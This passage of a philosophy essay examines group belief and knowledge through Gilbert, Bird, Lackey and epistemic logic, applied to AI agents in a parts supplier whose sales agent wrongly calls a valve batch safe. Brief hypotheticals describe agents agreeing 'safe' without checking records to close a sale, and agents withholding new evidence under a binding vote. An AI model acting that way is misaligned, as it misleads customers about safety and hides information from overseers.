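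Her case for functional accounts is weaker than her case against summative ones. Even if the department's belief is a functional state, only Dr X has the news. A functionalist could say that the department never had a belief about its next chair, which is hard to accept, or that news known only to Dr X is not yet the department's evidence. Brown lays some groundwork for the second answer by arguing that those who reject summative accounts of belief should also reject summative accounts of evidence. But that answer makes the test easier to pass, since a group cannot fail to respond to evidence that does not count as its own. A functionalist could also allow occasional lapses in a group that generally responds to evidence, but a summativist could then do the same. The accounts differ most clearly over groups that routinely ignore what their members know. Functional accounts can deny that such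 groups have beliefs, while summative accounts must still attribute a belief to them whenever enough of their members hold it.

### Agents that vote or sign off

An operator can have several AI agents vote on an answer, or require each of them to approve it before the system acts. Whether this creates a joint commitment depends on what the agents learn and do afterwards. De Ridder notes that voting can create one, provided the members know the others have agreed to let the result stand and they endorse the procedure, which they may do just by joining the group. If three agents send their votes to a program that passes the winning answer straight to a customer, no agent learns what the group decided, and the agents have not committed themselves to anything, even though the log contains a consensus.

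Now suppose the agents do see the result. We can then distinguish a joint commitment from a recorded consensus by whether the agents correct or sanction one that departs from the agreed answer. For example, a panel of three votes two to one that a bridge needs an inspection before it reopens, and the next day one of them tells a road planner that the bridge can reopen at once. The other two are treating the vote as binding if they tell the planner that the panel decided otherwise, ask the agent to retract, or stop accepting its work until it does. If they read the message and let it pass, the vote was only a record of what the three agents had answered the day before.

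An agent that thinks the bridge needs an inspection would probably correct the mistake even if there had been no vote, so the agent that lost the vote provides better evidence. If it corrects a colleague for departing from the result it voted against, it is upholding the panel's answer rather than its own. The same is true if it tells the planner, "The panel recommends an inspection, although my own assessment is different."

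Corrections are weaker evidence of joint acceptance when they come from something other than the agents themselves. A filter that blocks every message contradicting the vote will make the agents' answers uniform even if they would not hold each other to it. And since language models learn from text in which people often hold each other to agreements, an agent may produce a convincing rebuke even if no agent has an obligation to another. So even if the test shows that a vote works like a commitment, it doesn't establish that the agents have the obligations Gilbert describes.

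Instances that start after the vote raise a further problem because they never agreed to anything. Gilbert and Pilchman allow that members of a human group can commit themselves in advance to whatever their leader says, and so be committed to claims they have never heard. An instance instructed to uphold the panel's past decisions is in a similar position. But if someone deletes the instructions, the next instance may ignore the vote.

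A binding vote can also make a false answer last longer. If agents punish every departure from the agreed answer, an agent that finds new evidence may withhold it.

Part of Lackey's objection does not apply to fixed voting rules. Dunn describes three workers who will give up some pay for safety equipment only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the pay cut is bearable. Suppose each worker rejects a different condition, so that each condition gets two of the three votes. Every worker then thinks the sacrifice is unwarranted. But if the group's charter requires it to vote on each condition and draw its conclusion from the results, the group's view is that the sacrifice is warranted. This view follows from the workers' sincere beliefs and a rule they cannot change to suit themselves, so nobody chose it for convenience. An operator who wants a panel's answers to track evidence could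 likewise fix the rule before the agents see the question, and give them all the relevant records before they vote.

### What the parts supplier jointly accepted

The agents at the parts supplier never discussed or voted on whether batch 40 was safe at 90 °C, and they never signed off on an answer. On Gilbert's account, the firm therefore neither believes nor knows that the batch is unsafe. It also does not believe that the batch is safe, because the sales agent's statement to the customer was not a joint commitment. If the agents had agreed beforehand to let whatever the sales agent told customers stand as the firm's view, its statement would have committed all three of them to the claim that the batch was safe, including the testing agent, which had recorded the valve's temperature limit.

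The result is the same on Tuomela's account, because no operative members jointly accepted anything about the batch. If the ordering agent later read both records and corrected the sales agent, it would be pointing out a factual mistake rather than holding a colleague to an agreement.

Suppose the three agents had met to discuss the customer's question and agreed on "safe" without opening the records, because they wanted to close the sale. Gilbert's account would imply that the firm believed the batch was safe. De Ridder's would imply this only if each agent also thought that agreeing on an answer without looking anything up was a reliable way to answer a safety question.

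## Group belief as the role information plays in the whole system

A firm can act on information that none of its members has in mind and that nobody has agreed to. Suppose a firm's warehouse software counts the valves every night and orders more when there are fewer than twelve. One night it counts ten and orders more while all the staff are asleep. It sounds natural to say that the firm ordered valves because it thought it was running short. Functionalism and interpretationism can both make sense of this, because they identify a group's beliefs by the role information plays in the group as a whole.

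### Functionalism and interpretationism

Functionalism about groups applies the same standard to a group as to a person. Brown's example is the belief that it is raining. Signs of rain tend to cause this belief, and the belief tends to make someone who wants dry washing bring it in. The state that plays this role is presumably a brain state in a person, but in a laundry firm it could be a log entry, provided that weather reports change the entry and the entry leads the firm to bring the washing in.

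Christian List and Philip Pettit's work on group agents supports functionalism by setting out what a group needs to act. As Brown reports, they think a group counts as an agent only if its attitudes fit the facts, fit each other and lead to suitable actions, at least to a modest degree. Ordinary voting can produce attitudes that don't fit each other. If Dunn's three workers took a majority vote on the conclusion as well as on each condition, the group would accept all three conditions and also deny that all three hold. Nobody could plan from that combination, so List and Pettit suggest that such a group derive its conclusion from its views on the conditions, as the workers' charter requires.

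According to interpretationism, which Deborah Tollefsen defends for groups, a group has beliefs if an observer can predict its behaviour better by ascribing beliefs and desires to it and expecting it to act rationally on them. Dennett calls this way of predicting the intentional stance. Brown contrasts it with predicting an Olympic diver's path from her mass and the law of gravity, or predicting what a toaster will do from its design. Saying that the toaster wants to make toast and believes that ninety seconds of heat will do it adds nothing to the prediction. Ascribing beliefs and desires to people helps a great deal, and the same is often true of companies. If an airline believes that fuel prices will rise and wants to keep its costs down, an observer who doesn't know who works there can still expect it to buy fuel early.

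Functionalists and interpretationists usually agree about what a group believes, but they look at different evidence. An airline that buys fuel early every March, whatever the forecasts, may seem for a while to expect prices to rise. A functionalist can rule out that belief by examining how the airline places its orders, while an interpretationist has to consider what the airline would do in a March when prices were forecast to fall.

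### Bird on what science knows

Bird's *When Is There a Group that Knows?* asks when a collection of people is more than the sum of its members, when such a group knows something, and whether scientific knowledge belongs to a social entity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bird treats joint acceptance as one legitimate model of group belief among several, and adds a "distributed model" for tasks that involve too much information for one person, such as navigating Hutchins's ship.

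Povich's *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited* describes the two cases Bird uses to support this view. Dr Q. is a recluse who makes a discovery and dies without showing it to anyone. Dr N. publishes her discovery in a reputable journal, but after she dies everyone forgets it. No living scientist has either result in mind. Bird holds that the scientific community nevertheless knows Dr N.'s result, because publication made it accessible, but never knew Dr Q.'s.

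Hiller and Randall quote Bird's three conditions for a social structure that can know things. It must characteristically produce propositions, meaning claims that can be true or false. It must have mechanisms whose function is to make those claims true or more likely to be true. The claims must also feed into social action or further inquiry. Lackey, who restates the account to criticise it, adds that a particular claim is socially known only if it is true and accessible to the members who need it.

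*Are Philosophers Functionally Integrated Enough to Socially Know?* (Pharr, 2025) describes Bird's main example, the community of semiconductor physicists. These physicists publish their claims mostly in journal articles. Peer review filters the claims, and so does technical application, since a computer chip that depends on a false result may not work. Other physicists then use the results to design chips, particle accelerators and new experiments.

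These conditions are meant as social counterparts of what makes an individual a knower. A woman's senses and reasoning give her mostly true beliefs, her memory keeps them, and she uses them to decide what to do. She knows her sister's birthday even while she is thinking about something else. If the analogy holds, a journal does for science what memory does for her. *Alexander Bird, Knowing Science*, the BJPS Review of Books review of Bird's later book, objects that the analogy treats belief as a natural psychological kind, and argues that Dennett was right to regard it as a social construct. This objection matters less to an interpretationist, who already sees ascribing beliefs as a practice that people can extend to groups.

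The analogy also requires the members of a group to depend on each other, much as the parts of a mind do. Pharr argues that specialist communities in analytic philosophy do not yet meet this requirement. Most papers in semiconductor physics have two to twenty authors, who combine their work into a single result, whereas philosophers mostly write alone and use each other's work to improve their own. AI agents that write to a shared store but never draw on each other's entries are more like the philosophers.

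### Lackey's objection and the replies

Lackey argues that Bird's verdict on Dr N. conflicts with two plausible principles. The first is that if someone knows something, it is rational for them to act as if it is true. The second is that a group acts only if at least one member does something that contributes to the action. Suppose the scientific community approves a drug that is safe only if Dr N.'s result is correct. The scientists who approve it have never heard of the result, so the approval is irrational even if the drug turns out to be safe. By the first principle, the community does not know the result.

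Povich replies that people can act in accordance with what they know without acting on it. A driver who knows that a bridge is closed may turn off before it because she prefers the other road. She still knows about the closure, but it isn't why she turns. Approving the drug in ignorance of Dr N.'s paper is similar. To act on the result, the community would have to use the paper, and Povich imagines how it could. One automated system checks old results for signs of reliability, such as statistical power, and passes those that look reliable to a second system, which recommends drugs. The second system recommends a drug because of Dr N.'s paper, and someone clicks "approve" without learning of her result.

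This shows that a group can act on information that none of its members has in mind, but it supports Bird's view only where such systems exist. Without them, the paper cannot affect a decision until someone reads it, and by then at least one scientist knows the result. Bird could answer that a person who needs a prompt to recall a name still knows it. That is plausible if a prompt is likely. If anyone working on the drug would find the paper by searching the literature, science has the result in much the same way. But if nobody would look, it is hard to see why Dr N.'s result counts as known but Dr Q.'s does not, since someone could have searched Dr Q.'s desk too.

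Lackey makes the case harder by supposing that most scientists come to believe the opposite of Dr N.'s result, teach it and approve drugs that depend on it. She argues that the community now believes the opposite, and that this belief would defeat any knowledge it had of the result by taking away its justification. Povich suggests that the opposite belief may be the one that loses its justification, because the community could have checked its past results, a reliable process he compares to introspection. Even if he is right about justification, the community's teaching and its decisions about drugs follow the false claim. On a functional account, that is strong evidence that the community doesn't believe Dr N.'s result, although it ought to.

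Hiller and Randall discuss another of Lackey's cases, in which a group already relies on automation. The 47 members of a UN population commission separately enter data into a computer. It calculates that the birth rate of Latinos in the United States is rising and sends this to the New York Times, which reports it as the commission's finding. No member is aware of it. Lackey doubts that the commission acts when the computer sends the message, since a lift door that opens automatically doesn't act either. She adds that the members, if asked, would vote against more funding for programmes for Latinos, because they would have no evidence of the rise.

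Hiller and Randall answer that a vote of the members is the wrong way to draw on what the commission knows, just as a survey of the sailors would be the wrong way to find out where Hutchins's ship is. Individuals also fail to use what they know when caught off guard. The commission could also have decided in advance to vote for the funding if the computer found a rise. An intern could then cast the vote without seeing the figures, and the finding would still determine the vote.

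That is a good answer for a commission that has passed such a resolution. Lackey's commission has not passed one, so its finding reaches the newspaper but doesn't affect its votes. It may be best to say that the commission believes the birth rate is rising for the purpose of publishing statistics but not of allocating money.

Lackey's missing-child case is closer to the parts supplier case. One Chicago police officer knows that seven-year-old Jimmy Smith is missing. A second, who lives next door to Jimmy, knows he was wearing a Frida Kahlo T-shirt that morning. A third saw a child of that age in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt walking with a man in a park. No officer knows more than one of these facts. Lackey takes Bird's account to imply that the police know the child in the park was probably Jimmy, because the information is accessible to them. Hiller and Randall agree with her that the police do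 not know this, and conclude that accessibility is not enough for knowledge. The police should have known, because finding missing children is one of their aims and they had no working way of combining the reports.

In another version of the case, every officer files reports in a central system, which matches them and prints an alert. A clerk carries the alert to the mayor without reading it. Hiller and Randall say that the police now know about Jimmy, although no officer does. If the system had silently broken down, the police would not have known, even though every officer's mind would have been the same. *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited* defends the more cautious view that some group knowledge goes beyond what members know, but all of it depends on features of individuals. This view seems to rule out a difference in group knowledge that comes only from a machine. With AI agents,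 the disagreement is partly about what counts as an individual, since a program that matches reports could be either a member of the group or a piece of equipment.

Hiller and Randall quote Bird as saying that accessibility is only the usual means to something more important, "the capacity of the knowledge to play a social role". They illustrate the difference with two archives. Researchers expect to build on old papers, so they keep indexes to find them. Police officers who open their archive only when a particular need arises do not rely on it in this way, so a clue in a long-buried file is not part of what the police know.

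### Four questions for a shared memory

These arguments suggest a test for whether a record in a shared memory is one of the system's beliefs:

1. Does the record come from evidence?
2. Does it change when the evidence changes?
3. Do agents retrieve it when it is relevant?
4. Does it affect what the system does?

The questions about evidence reflect the idea that beliefs should fit the world, which is also the purpose of Bird's truth-filtering mechanisms. The question about retrieval is included because accessibility alone was not enough in the missing-child case. The question about action is whether the record affects what the system does, which excludes a system that just happens to behave as if the record were true.

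An operator can investigate all four by experiment. Brown (2022), in *Group Belief for a Reason*, treats what would have happened if things had been different as evidence of what a belief is based on. If someone believes a story because an acquaintance told it to them, they would normally not have believed it otherwise, and would give it up on learning that the acquaintance was unreliable. With a copy of an AI system, the operator can change a test result and see whether the record changes, ask a question that the record bears on and see whether an agent opens it, or edit the record and see whether the answer changes. If an agent gives the same answer whatever the record contains, it may be drawing on something else. This evidence is not conclusive, because an agent with two good sources may give the same answer after losing one.

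The results will usually be a matter of degree. An agent might retrieve a relevant record 95 times out of 100, and there is no particular rate of retrieval at which a record becomes a belief. The results can also differ between activities, as with the UN commission.

The test does not require any one agent to see all the evidence. Brown's example is the theorem classifying the finite simple groups, which are basic structures in algebra. More than a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof, mostly between 1961 and 1981, and an estimate at the time put its length at 5,000 to 10,000 pages. No one person could check it all, but different people could check different parts, so someone would probably have found a serious error. Agents could divide the checking in the same way, provided that an error one of them found would change what the others relied on.

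### The valve records

Both of the parts supplier's records come from evidence. The example leaves open whether they would change with the evidence, for instance whether the ordering agent would correct its entry if the factory switched to another valve. If the agent would correct the entry and also consults it when buying spares, then the firm believes that batch 40 uses valve V, at least for the purpose of buying parts.

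But no record contains the conclusion that batch 40 is unsafe at 90 °C, and nothing in the firm's routine brings the two records together when a customer asks. So by this test the firm neither believes nor knows that the batch is unsafe, although, like the police in the missing-child case, it should have known.

Functionalists and interpretationists may disagree about whether the firm believes that the batch is safe. The sales agent's statement did not come from any evidence about the batch, which gives a functionalist a reason to deny that the firm has this belief. An interpretationist would ask how the agent answers other questions. If it says "safe" to everything, an observer can predict its answers from that habit, and ascribing a belief adds nothing. But suppose it says "safe" at 90 °C and "not safe" at 300 °C, and the firm ships its goods accordingly. An observer could then predict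 much of the firm's behaviour by supposing that it believes the batch is safe at 90 °C.

Now suppose the sales agent's software checks the store before every answer. A search for batch 40 finds the order record, which names valve V, and a search for valve V finds the test result. The software puts both records into the sales agent's context, and the agent tells the customer that the batch is not safe at 90 °C. If the testing agent later found that the valve could withstand 120 °C and replaced its entry, the answer would change. The firm can now reliably reach the conclusion when it matters, so it believes, and knows, that the batch is unsafe at 90 °C.

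Once the sales agent has drawn the conclusion, a summativist can agree that the firm believes it, if the sales agent is the operative member on safety questions. The accounts differ about the period before the customer asks, when no instance has drawn the conclusion but the firm is already set up to act on it. A functionalist can say that the firm already believes it implicitly, as people believe that there are fewer than eleven planets before anyone asks.

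This belief would depend on software details that none of the agents may know about. The test result mentions valve V but not batch 40, so a program that searched only for the batch number would miss it. If a software update removed the second search, the firm would lose its knowledge even though every record and every agent's context stayed the same.

Hiller and Randall make group knowledge depend on a group's purposes. If a chess club and a basketball team have the same members, they say, the team does not know a chess opening that every player knows, because it is not organised to handle that sort of fact. The supplier might similarly object that its sales agent exists to sell parts, not to give safety advice. But a firm should not be able to avoid knowing something by writing a narrow job description. The supplier answers customers' questions about safe temperatures, so handling such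 facts is part of what it does.

### Thermostats and libraries

Critics may say that the test counts too much as belief. A thermostat's reading comes from the temperature of the room, changes with it, is always available and switches the heating on and off. The reading seems to meet all four conditions, yet few people would say that a thermostat believes the room is cold.

The best reply is that the four questions identify beliefs only within a system complex enough to have them. A belief can combine with many other beliefs and serve many goals. Someone who believes it is raining may fetch the washing in, cancel a picnic or leave the garden unwatered, depending on what else she believes and wants. The thermostat's reading can only switch the heating on or off. Anyone who knows what a thermostat is for can predict what it will do, so ascribing beliefs to it adds nothing, as with the toaster.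 By contrast, the record about valve V could lead the supplier to refuse a sale, choose another valve or recall a batch.

This is a difference of degree, and the warehouse software that counts valves and orders more is much like a thermostat. If its count is used only for reordering, there is little reason to call it a belief. The case is stronger if the sales staff also use the count to promise delivery dates and the accountants use it to value the stock.

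A library holds far more information than any thermostat, and readers can find most of it, but the library does not act on what its books say or revise them when new evidence refutes them. It can keep a defence of astrology near an astronomy textbook without believing either. Librarians do correct the catalogue when they move a book, and they rely on it when a reader asks for one. So a library might believe that a book is on the third floor without believing anything in the book. A shared memory that agents write to but seldom read is like the library's books, however accurate its entries are.

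A more serious doubt concerns what gives a record its meaning. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* points out that people can divide up a cognitive task without the group having any cognitive states beyond their own. It argues that a group's states would count as cognitive only if they had original intentionality, which means being about something in their own right. A line on a map is about a coastline only because people use it that way, and the entry about valve V may likewise get its meaning from the people whose language it is written in. A record could pass on all four counts and still have only this borrowed meaning. Functionalists and interpretationists can reply that a record has all the meaning a belief needs if evidence shapes it and it guides a wide range of actions. Someone who rejects that reply can still use the test to identify which records guide a system, but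 should not call those records beliefs.

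## Distributed knowledge in epistemic logic

The parts supplier's two records together determine whether batch 40 is safe at 90 °C, even though no agent has combined them. Between them, the agents have what epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, calls distributed knowledge. Halpern and Moses (1990) describe it in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, alongside several stronger kinds of group knowledge. They wanted to help engineers design networks of computers in which each machine can act only on its own information.

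### Four possible worlds

A possible world is one complete way things could be, as far as the question at hand goes. Someone who lacks information can't tell which world is the actual one, but they know a claim if it is true in every world they consider possible. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of someone walking in San Francisco on a sunny day with no news of London. San Francisco is sunny in every world he considers possible, so he knows that it is sunny there. London is sunny in some of those worlds and rainy in others, so he doesn't know London's weather. If a reliable source tells him that London is sunny, he can rule out the worlds in which it is raining there.

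The valve example involves two propositions: batch 40 uses valve V, and valve V fails above 80 °C. Each can be true or false, which gives four worlds. We assume that only valve V could make the batch dangerous.

| World | Batch 40 uses valve V | Valve V fails above 80 °C | Batch 40 at 90 °C | Worlds open to the ordering agent | Worlds open to the testing agent | Worlds open to the sales agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
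| 1 (actual) | yes | yes | unsafe | open | open | open |
| 2 | yes | no | safe | open | ruled out | open |
| 3 | no | yes | safe | ruled out | open | open |
| 4 | no | no | safe | ruled out | ruled out | open |

The ordering agent knows that the batch uses valve V, which leaves worlds 1 and 2. The batch is unsafe in world 1 and safe in world 2, so the agent doesn't know whether it is safe. The testing agent can't tell world 1 from world 3, where the batch is also safe, and the sales agent can't rule out any world. Only world 1 is compatible with what all three agents know, so someone who combined their knowledge could conclude that the batch is unsafe. The agents therefore have distributed knowledge that the batch is unsafe, even though none of them knows it.

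### From distributed to common knowledge

For any group and any claim p, Halpern and Moses distinguish these states:

- Distributed knowledge (Dp): p is true in every world that no member can rule out.
- Someone knows (Sp): at least one member knows p.
- Mutual knowledge, or "everyone knows" (Ep): every member knows p, so p is true in every world that any member leaves open.
- Common knowledge (Cp): everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on without end.

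Common knowledge of a proposition p implies mutual knowledge of p, which implies that someone knows p, which implies distributed knowledge of p. Distributed knowledge of p implies that p is true, because true information cannot rule out the actual world. *Introduction and Overview*, the opening chapter of the textbook by Fagin and colleagues, describes distributed knowledge as what a "wise man" would know if he had complete knowledge of what each member knows. It also repeats the computer scientist John McCarthy's description of common knowledge as what "any fool" knows.

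Possible worlds let us check for common knowledge without going through infinitely many levels. The check starts at the actual world and moves to any world that some member leaves open there. From each of those, it moves to any world that some member would leave open if that world were the actual one, and so on. A claim is common knowledge if it is true in every world reached this way. At the parts supplier, the ordering agent leaves world 2 open. In world 2, the testing agent would know that the valve holds up but not whether the batch uses it, so it would leave world 4 open. All four worlds can be reached, so neither record is common knowledge.

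People can sometimes work out more from common knowledge than from mutual knowledge. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, two children, Alice and Bob, both have muddy foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that they are. Both already knew what he announced. But Alice had thought that her own forehead might be clean, in which case Bob would have seen no mud. After the announcement, she knows that Bob knows at least one of them is muddy. When he can't answer the first question, she realises that he must see mud on her, so she can answer the second. Telling each child privately would not have helped them.

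### What a message to everyone changes

Suppose the ordering agent announces that batch 40 uses valve V, on a channel that all three agents read and know they all read. Everyone can now rule out worlds 3 and 4. The testing agent had already ruled out world 2, so it now knows the batch is unsafe. The other two still consider worlds 1 and 2 possible. If the testing agent then announces its result, the others can rule out world 2 as well, and it becomes common knowledge among the three that the batch is unsafe.

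In Halpern and Moses's terms, fact discovery occurs when a member of a group comes to know something that was only distributed knowledge, and fact publication occurs when a fact becomes common knowledge. One of their examples of discovery is detecting a deadlock, in which programs wait for one another in a circle and none can continue. The machines in a network may have distributed knowledge of a deadlock that no single machine knows about, and a detection algorithm combines their information.

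Publication, which makes a fact common knowledge, is much harder than discovery. Halpern and Moses prove that agents cannot attain common knowledge when messages might not arrive. They illustrate this with two divisions of an army on separate hills, which will win only if they attack together. One general sends a messenger to propose a time, but the enemy may capture him, so she won't attack until she hears that he arrived. Her colleague sends a confirmation, but he won't attack until he hears that it arrived. No number of confirmations is enough. Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, practical systems can't attain common knowledge, and they define weaker versions that such systems can attain. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes another definition for changing situations in which common knowledge as traditionally defined does not arise.

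This is a problem for Gilbert's account of group belief, because a joint commitment requires common knowledge that everyone is ready to make it. On a strict reading, agents with an unreliable channel could not jointly commit to anything. Common belief may be a more realistic requirement. Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can*, describe two agents that look into a box at different times. One sees the number 2. Someone secretly lowers it to 1 before the other looks. Each saw the other look, so each believes that the number is below 3, believes that the other believes this, and so on. They don't have common knowledge, because they never saw the number together.

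The parts supplier needs much less than this. The sales agent can avoid giving the customer a wrong answer if it knows that the batch is unsafe before it replies.

Agents that share a memory may still need that step. Halpern and Moses point out that all the kinds of group knowledge coincide if processors share a memory and know whatever follows from its contents. By that standard, the sales agent knew all along that the batch was unsafe. But Halpern and Moses also require an agent's knowledge to depend only on what it started with and what it has observed since. The two records don't count towards what the sales agent knows, because it never opened them.

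### Perfect reasoners who need not speak

The possible-worlds definition assumes perfect reasoning. If a claim follows from what an agent knows, it is true in every world the agent leaves open, so the agent counts as knowing it too. *A Model for Knowledge*, the textbook's second chapter, notes that a child in the mud puzzle who was "not particularly bright" might have enough information and still fail to work out the answer. If the sales agent has both valve records in its context but tells the customer that the batch is safe, it still counts as knowing that the batch is unsafe. Likewise, anyone who knows the rules of chess "knows" whether White can force a win. The definition sets no limit on the length of the derivation, whereas Dennett's test for implicit belief required the conclusion to be swiftly derivable.

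The definition also doesn't require agents to communicate or be able to. Two agents on unconnected machines have the same distributed knowledge as two agents with the same information that exchange messages. Galimullin and Kuijer (2025), in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, call distributed knowledge "a kind of hypothetical knowledge" and compare twelve definitions that differ in what the agents can share. These differences can matter. If the supplier's agents could share only verdicts, like the agents in the experiment by Savcisens and colleagues, they would never combine their facts.

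Some distributed knowledge would disappear if the agents talked. Take the claim "batch 40 is unsafe and no agent knows it." This is true in world 1, the only world open to all three agents, so they have distributed knowledge of it. But once they pool their information, they all know that the batch is unsafe, and the claim becomes false. Ågotnes and Wáng (2016), in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*, therefore introduce a separate operator for what is true after a group has shared everything. *Group knowledge and individual introspection* (2023) instead defines distributed knowledge as what the members come to know by sharing their information. This definition seems closer to what people want to know when they ask what a group could find out.

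### When members contradict each other

Knowledge has to be true, so the actual world always remains when a group pools what its members know. Beliefs can be false, so pooling them can rule out every world. Suppose a fourth agent has read only an old test report, according to which valve V does not fail above 80 °C. This agent leaves worlds 2 and 4 open. The ordering agent leaves 1 and 2 open, and the testing agent 1 and 3, so no world is open to all of them. A claim counts as a distributed belief if it is false in none of the remaining worlds. When no worlds remain, every claim meets this condition, so the group believes both that the batch is safe and that it is unsafe.

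Hu and colleagues note that logicians usually resolve such conflicts by ranking agents or claims and keeping the higher-ranked one. They propose two definitions, one that tolerates contradictory group beliefs and one that removes the conflicting beliefs. Two papers from 2025 try to preserve more of what the members know.

#### Virtual group belief

Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes (2025), in *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models*, pool the members' evidence instead of their beliefs. They represent each piece of evidence as the set of worlds in which it is accurate. Some evidence is certain, but most of it could be misleading, and pieces can contradict each other. Agents combine compatible pieces to draw further conclusions. An agent believes a claim if it has evidence for the claim that is compatible with all its other evidence, including every combination of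 compatible pieces. If that evidence is also accurate, the agent knows the claim, though not with certainty. A group believes a claim if its members' pooled evidence meets the same condition for belief. The models are called topological because they borrow their rules for combining sets from topology.

At the parts supplier, the order record and the new test together point to world 1, while the order record and the old test point to world 2. The order record is compatible with either test, so the group believes that the batch uses valve V. Concluding that the batch is unsafe also requires the new test, which the old test contradicts, so the group has no belief about whether the batch is safe. Without the old test, it would have believed, correctly, that the batch was unsafe, so the additional information removed a true belief.

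A group can fail to believe something that every member knows. Baltag and colleagues imagine that a lawyer, Charles, has murdered his wife. In their story, either the killing or the intent to kill is enough to make him guilty. Alice, the jury leader, has heard a true report that he asked about collecting life insurance shortly before the death, which shows intent, and a false alibi from his friend. Bob, a detective, has a statement from a drunk witness who saw the killing, and love letters that Charles forged to suggest he meant no harm. The alibi doesn't conflict with the evidence of intent, and the letters don't conflict with the evidence of the killing, so Alice and Bob each know that Charles is guilty. When they pool their evidence, the alibi undermines Bob's witness and the letters undermine Alice's evidence of intent, so as a group they have reasonable doubt about his guilt.

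Some logicians see this as a defect, because a larger group should have at least as much distributed knowledge as a smaller one. It does on the standard definition, since extra members can only rule out more worlds. Baltag and colleagues reply that people can't reliably tell which of their beliefs amount to knowledge, so they can't share only those. They can share their evidence, but some of it may mislead the others. The reply is convincing if the aim is to predict what members would think after an open discussion. Baltag and colleagues prove that a group's virtual belief is exactly what each member would believe after the group had shared all its evidence. But the trial also shows that the resulting belief can be further from the truth than what the members believed beforehand.

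#### Graded distributed belief

Virtual group belief gives a careful new test and a doubtful old one the same weight. Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) instead weight each statement an agent believes with a whole number that measures how strongly the agent believes it. They then add up the group members' weights for each statement. The group believes a claim to degree k if the claim would still follow after removing any statements with a total weight of up to k. In their main example, a committee will fund a project only if its idea is innovative and its team is strong. Ann believes that the idea is innovative and Bob believes that the team is strong, so together they believe that the project deserves funding, although neither has a view on both conditions.

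Suppose the order record has weight 3, the new test 5 and the old test 2. Each world's penalty is then the total weight of the statements one would have to drop to keep that world possible.

| World | Statements to drop | Total weight | Batch 40 at 90 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old test | 2 | unsafe |
| 2 | new test | 5 | safe |
| 3 | order record and old test | 3 + 2 = 5 | safe |
| 4 | order record and new test | 3 + 5 = 8 | safe |

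If one can remove a weight of at most 1, nothing can be dropped and the contradiction remains, so every claim still follows. Removing a weight of 2 is enough to drop the old test, which leaves only world 1 possible. No other world becomes possible until one can remove a weight of 5. The group therefore believes to degree 4 that the batch is unsafe. It also believes to degree 1 that the batch is safe, but only because every claim follows from a contradiction. Lorini and Rozplokhas measure disagreement by the smallest weight one must remove to restore consistency, which is 2 here.

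They acknowledge that adding weights assumes that the agents are independent and count equally. Copies of one model can easily violate this assumption. If three copies read the same old test and each gives it weight 2, the test's total weight rises to 6. World 1 now has a penalty of 6 and world 2 still has a penalty of 5, so the group believes to degree 5 that the batch is safe, although nobody has run another test. An operator could avoid this by weighting reports rather than the agents that read them. Virtual group belief doesn't have this problem, because adding the same evidence twice changes nothing.

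### A state of the group or a measure of what it could find out

Distributed knowledge depends on information that members already have, which is some reason to call it a present state of the group. It also captures a difference that summative accounts struggled to explain. If the supplier had never tested valve V, no agent could rule out world 2, so the agents would not have distributed knowledge that batch 40 is unsafe and could not have learned it by talking to each other.

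But distributed knowledge need not affect what a group does. Halpern and Moses point out that agents can act only on their own local information. The supplier's agents had distributed knowledge that the batch was unsafe, yet one of them told a customer that it was safe. Such knowledge may fail the functional test for a shared memory, which is whether agents retrieve a record and whether it affects what the system does.

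The members of a group can have distributed knowledge without any connection to each other. If a clerk in Lisbon knows that a batch uses valve V, and an engineer in Osaka knows that valve V fails above 80 °C, they have distributed knowledge that the batch is unsafe at 90 °C, even if they have never met or worked for the same company. It would be strange to conclude that they form a group that knows this, or to blame them for failing to warn anyone.

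Distributed knowledge is therefore better understood as a measure of what a group could find out by pooling what its members know. The operator of a system of agents can compare the agents' distributed knowledge with what at least one of them already knows to see how much they could gain from better communication. Experiments are needed to establish whether language-model agents do pool their facts. Whether a company should answer for the sum of what its employees know is a legal question for the courts to decide.

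Software that gathers the relevant records before every answer can turn distributed knowledge into what a functionalist would call the firm's knowledge. The agents had the same distributed knowledge before anyone installed the software, so the change comes from the software.

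## The case against group belief, and for several kinds of it

Several philosophers, including K. Brad Wray, A. W. M. Meijers and Raul Hakli, doubt that groups can believe things. Margaret Gilbert calls them rejectionists. Broncano-Berrocal quotes Wray as saying that when people ascribe a belief to a group, "what the group does is accept the view in question, not believe it."

### Why a group's view might be an acceptance

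Rejectionists argue that group views, on Gilbert's account, are not beliefs, because members create them by agreeing to them and beliefs are involuntary. Suppose a board agrees that its pension fund has enough money, because admitting a shortfall would cause a strike. A month later the staff strike anyway, and the board agrees that the fund is short. It has seen no new figures, and none of the directors could change her own mind like that.

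The same argument works with other marks of belief. Gilbert and Pilchman list six that rejectionists use: belief is involuntary, aims at truth, responds to evidence, ought to fit with the believer's other beliefs, stays the same from one setting to another, and comes in degrees. Acceptance differs from belief on all six. A group can even agree on a position its members know to be contradictory, as two merging political parties might do to keep both sets of voters. People can accept a known contradiction for the sake of argument, but it is doubtful that anyone can believe one.

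Gilbert replied in *Belief and acceptance as features of groups* (2002) that the members, not the group, choose the group's view. Gilbert and Pilchman illustrate this with six strangers in a train compartment. One says that it is too stuffy, and the others murmur agreement. On Gilbert's account, the six become a group by agreeing, so there was no group beforehand to choose the view. Nobody can accept a claim on someone else's behalf without authority, and the strangers had no authority to do so for the group, so the group's view is not an acceptance.

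This is ingenious, but it doesn't remove the worry about the pension fund. The board existed before it agreed on anything, and it could settle on whatever view it found useful. Gilbert and Pilchman discuss a similar case, in which a couple first decide that they need to believe their future is bright and then agree that it is. Gilbert and Pilchman point out that the couple might be interrupted before they reach the second step. Hakli thinks the second step needs nothing special, and he seems to be right. Someone who decides to stand up might be interrupted too, but standing up is still voluntary.

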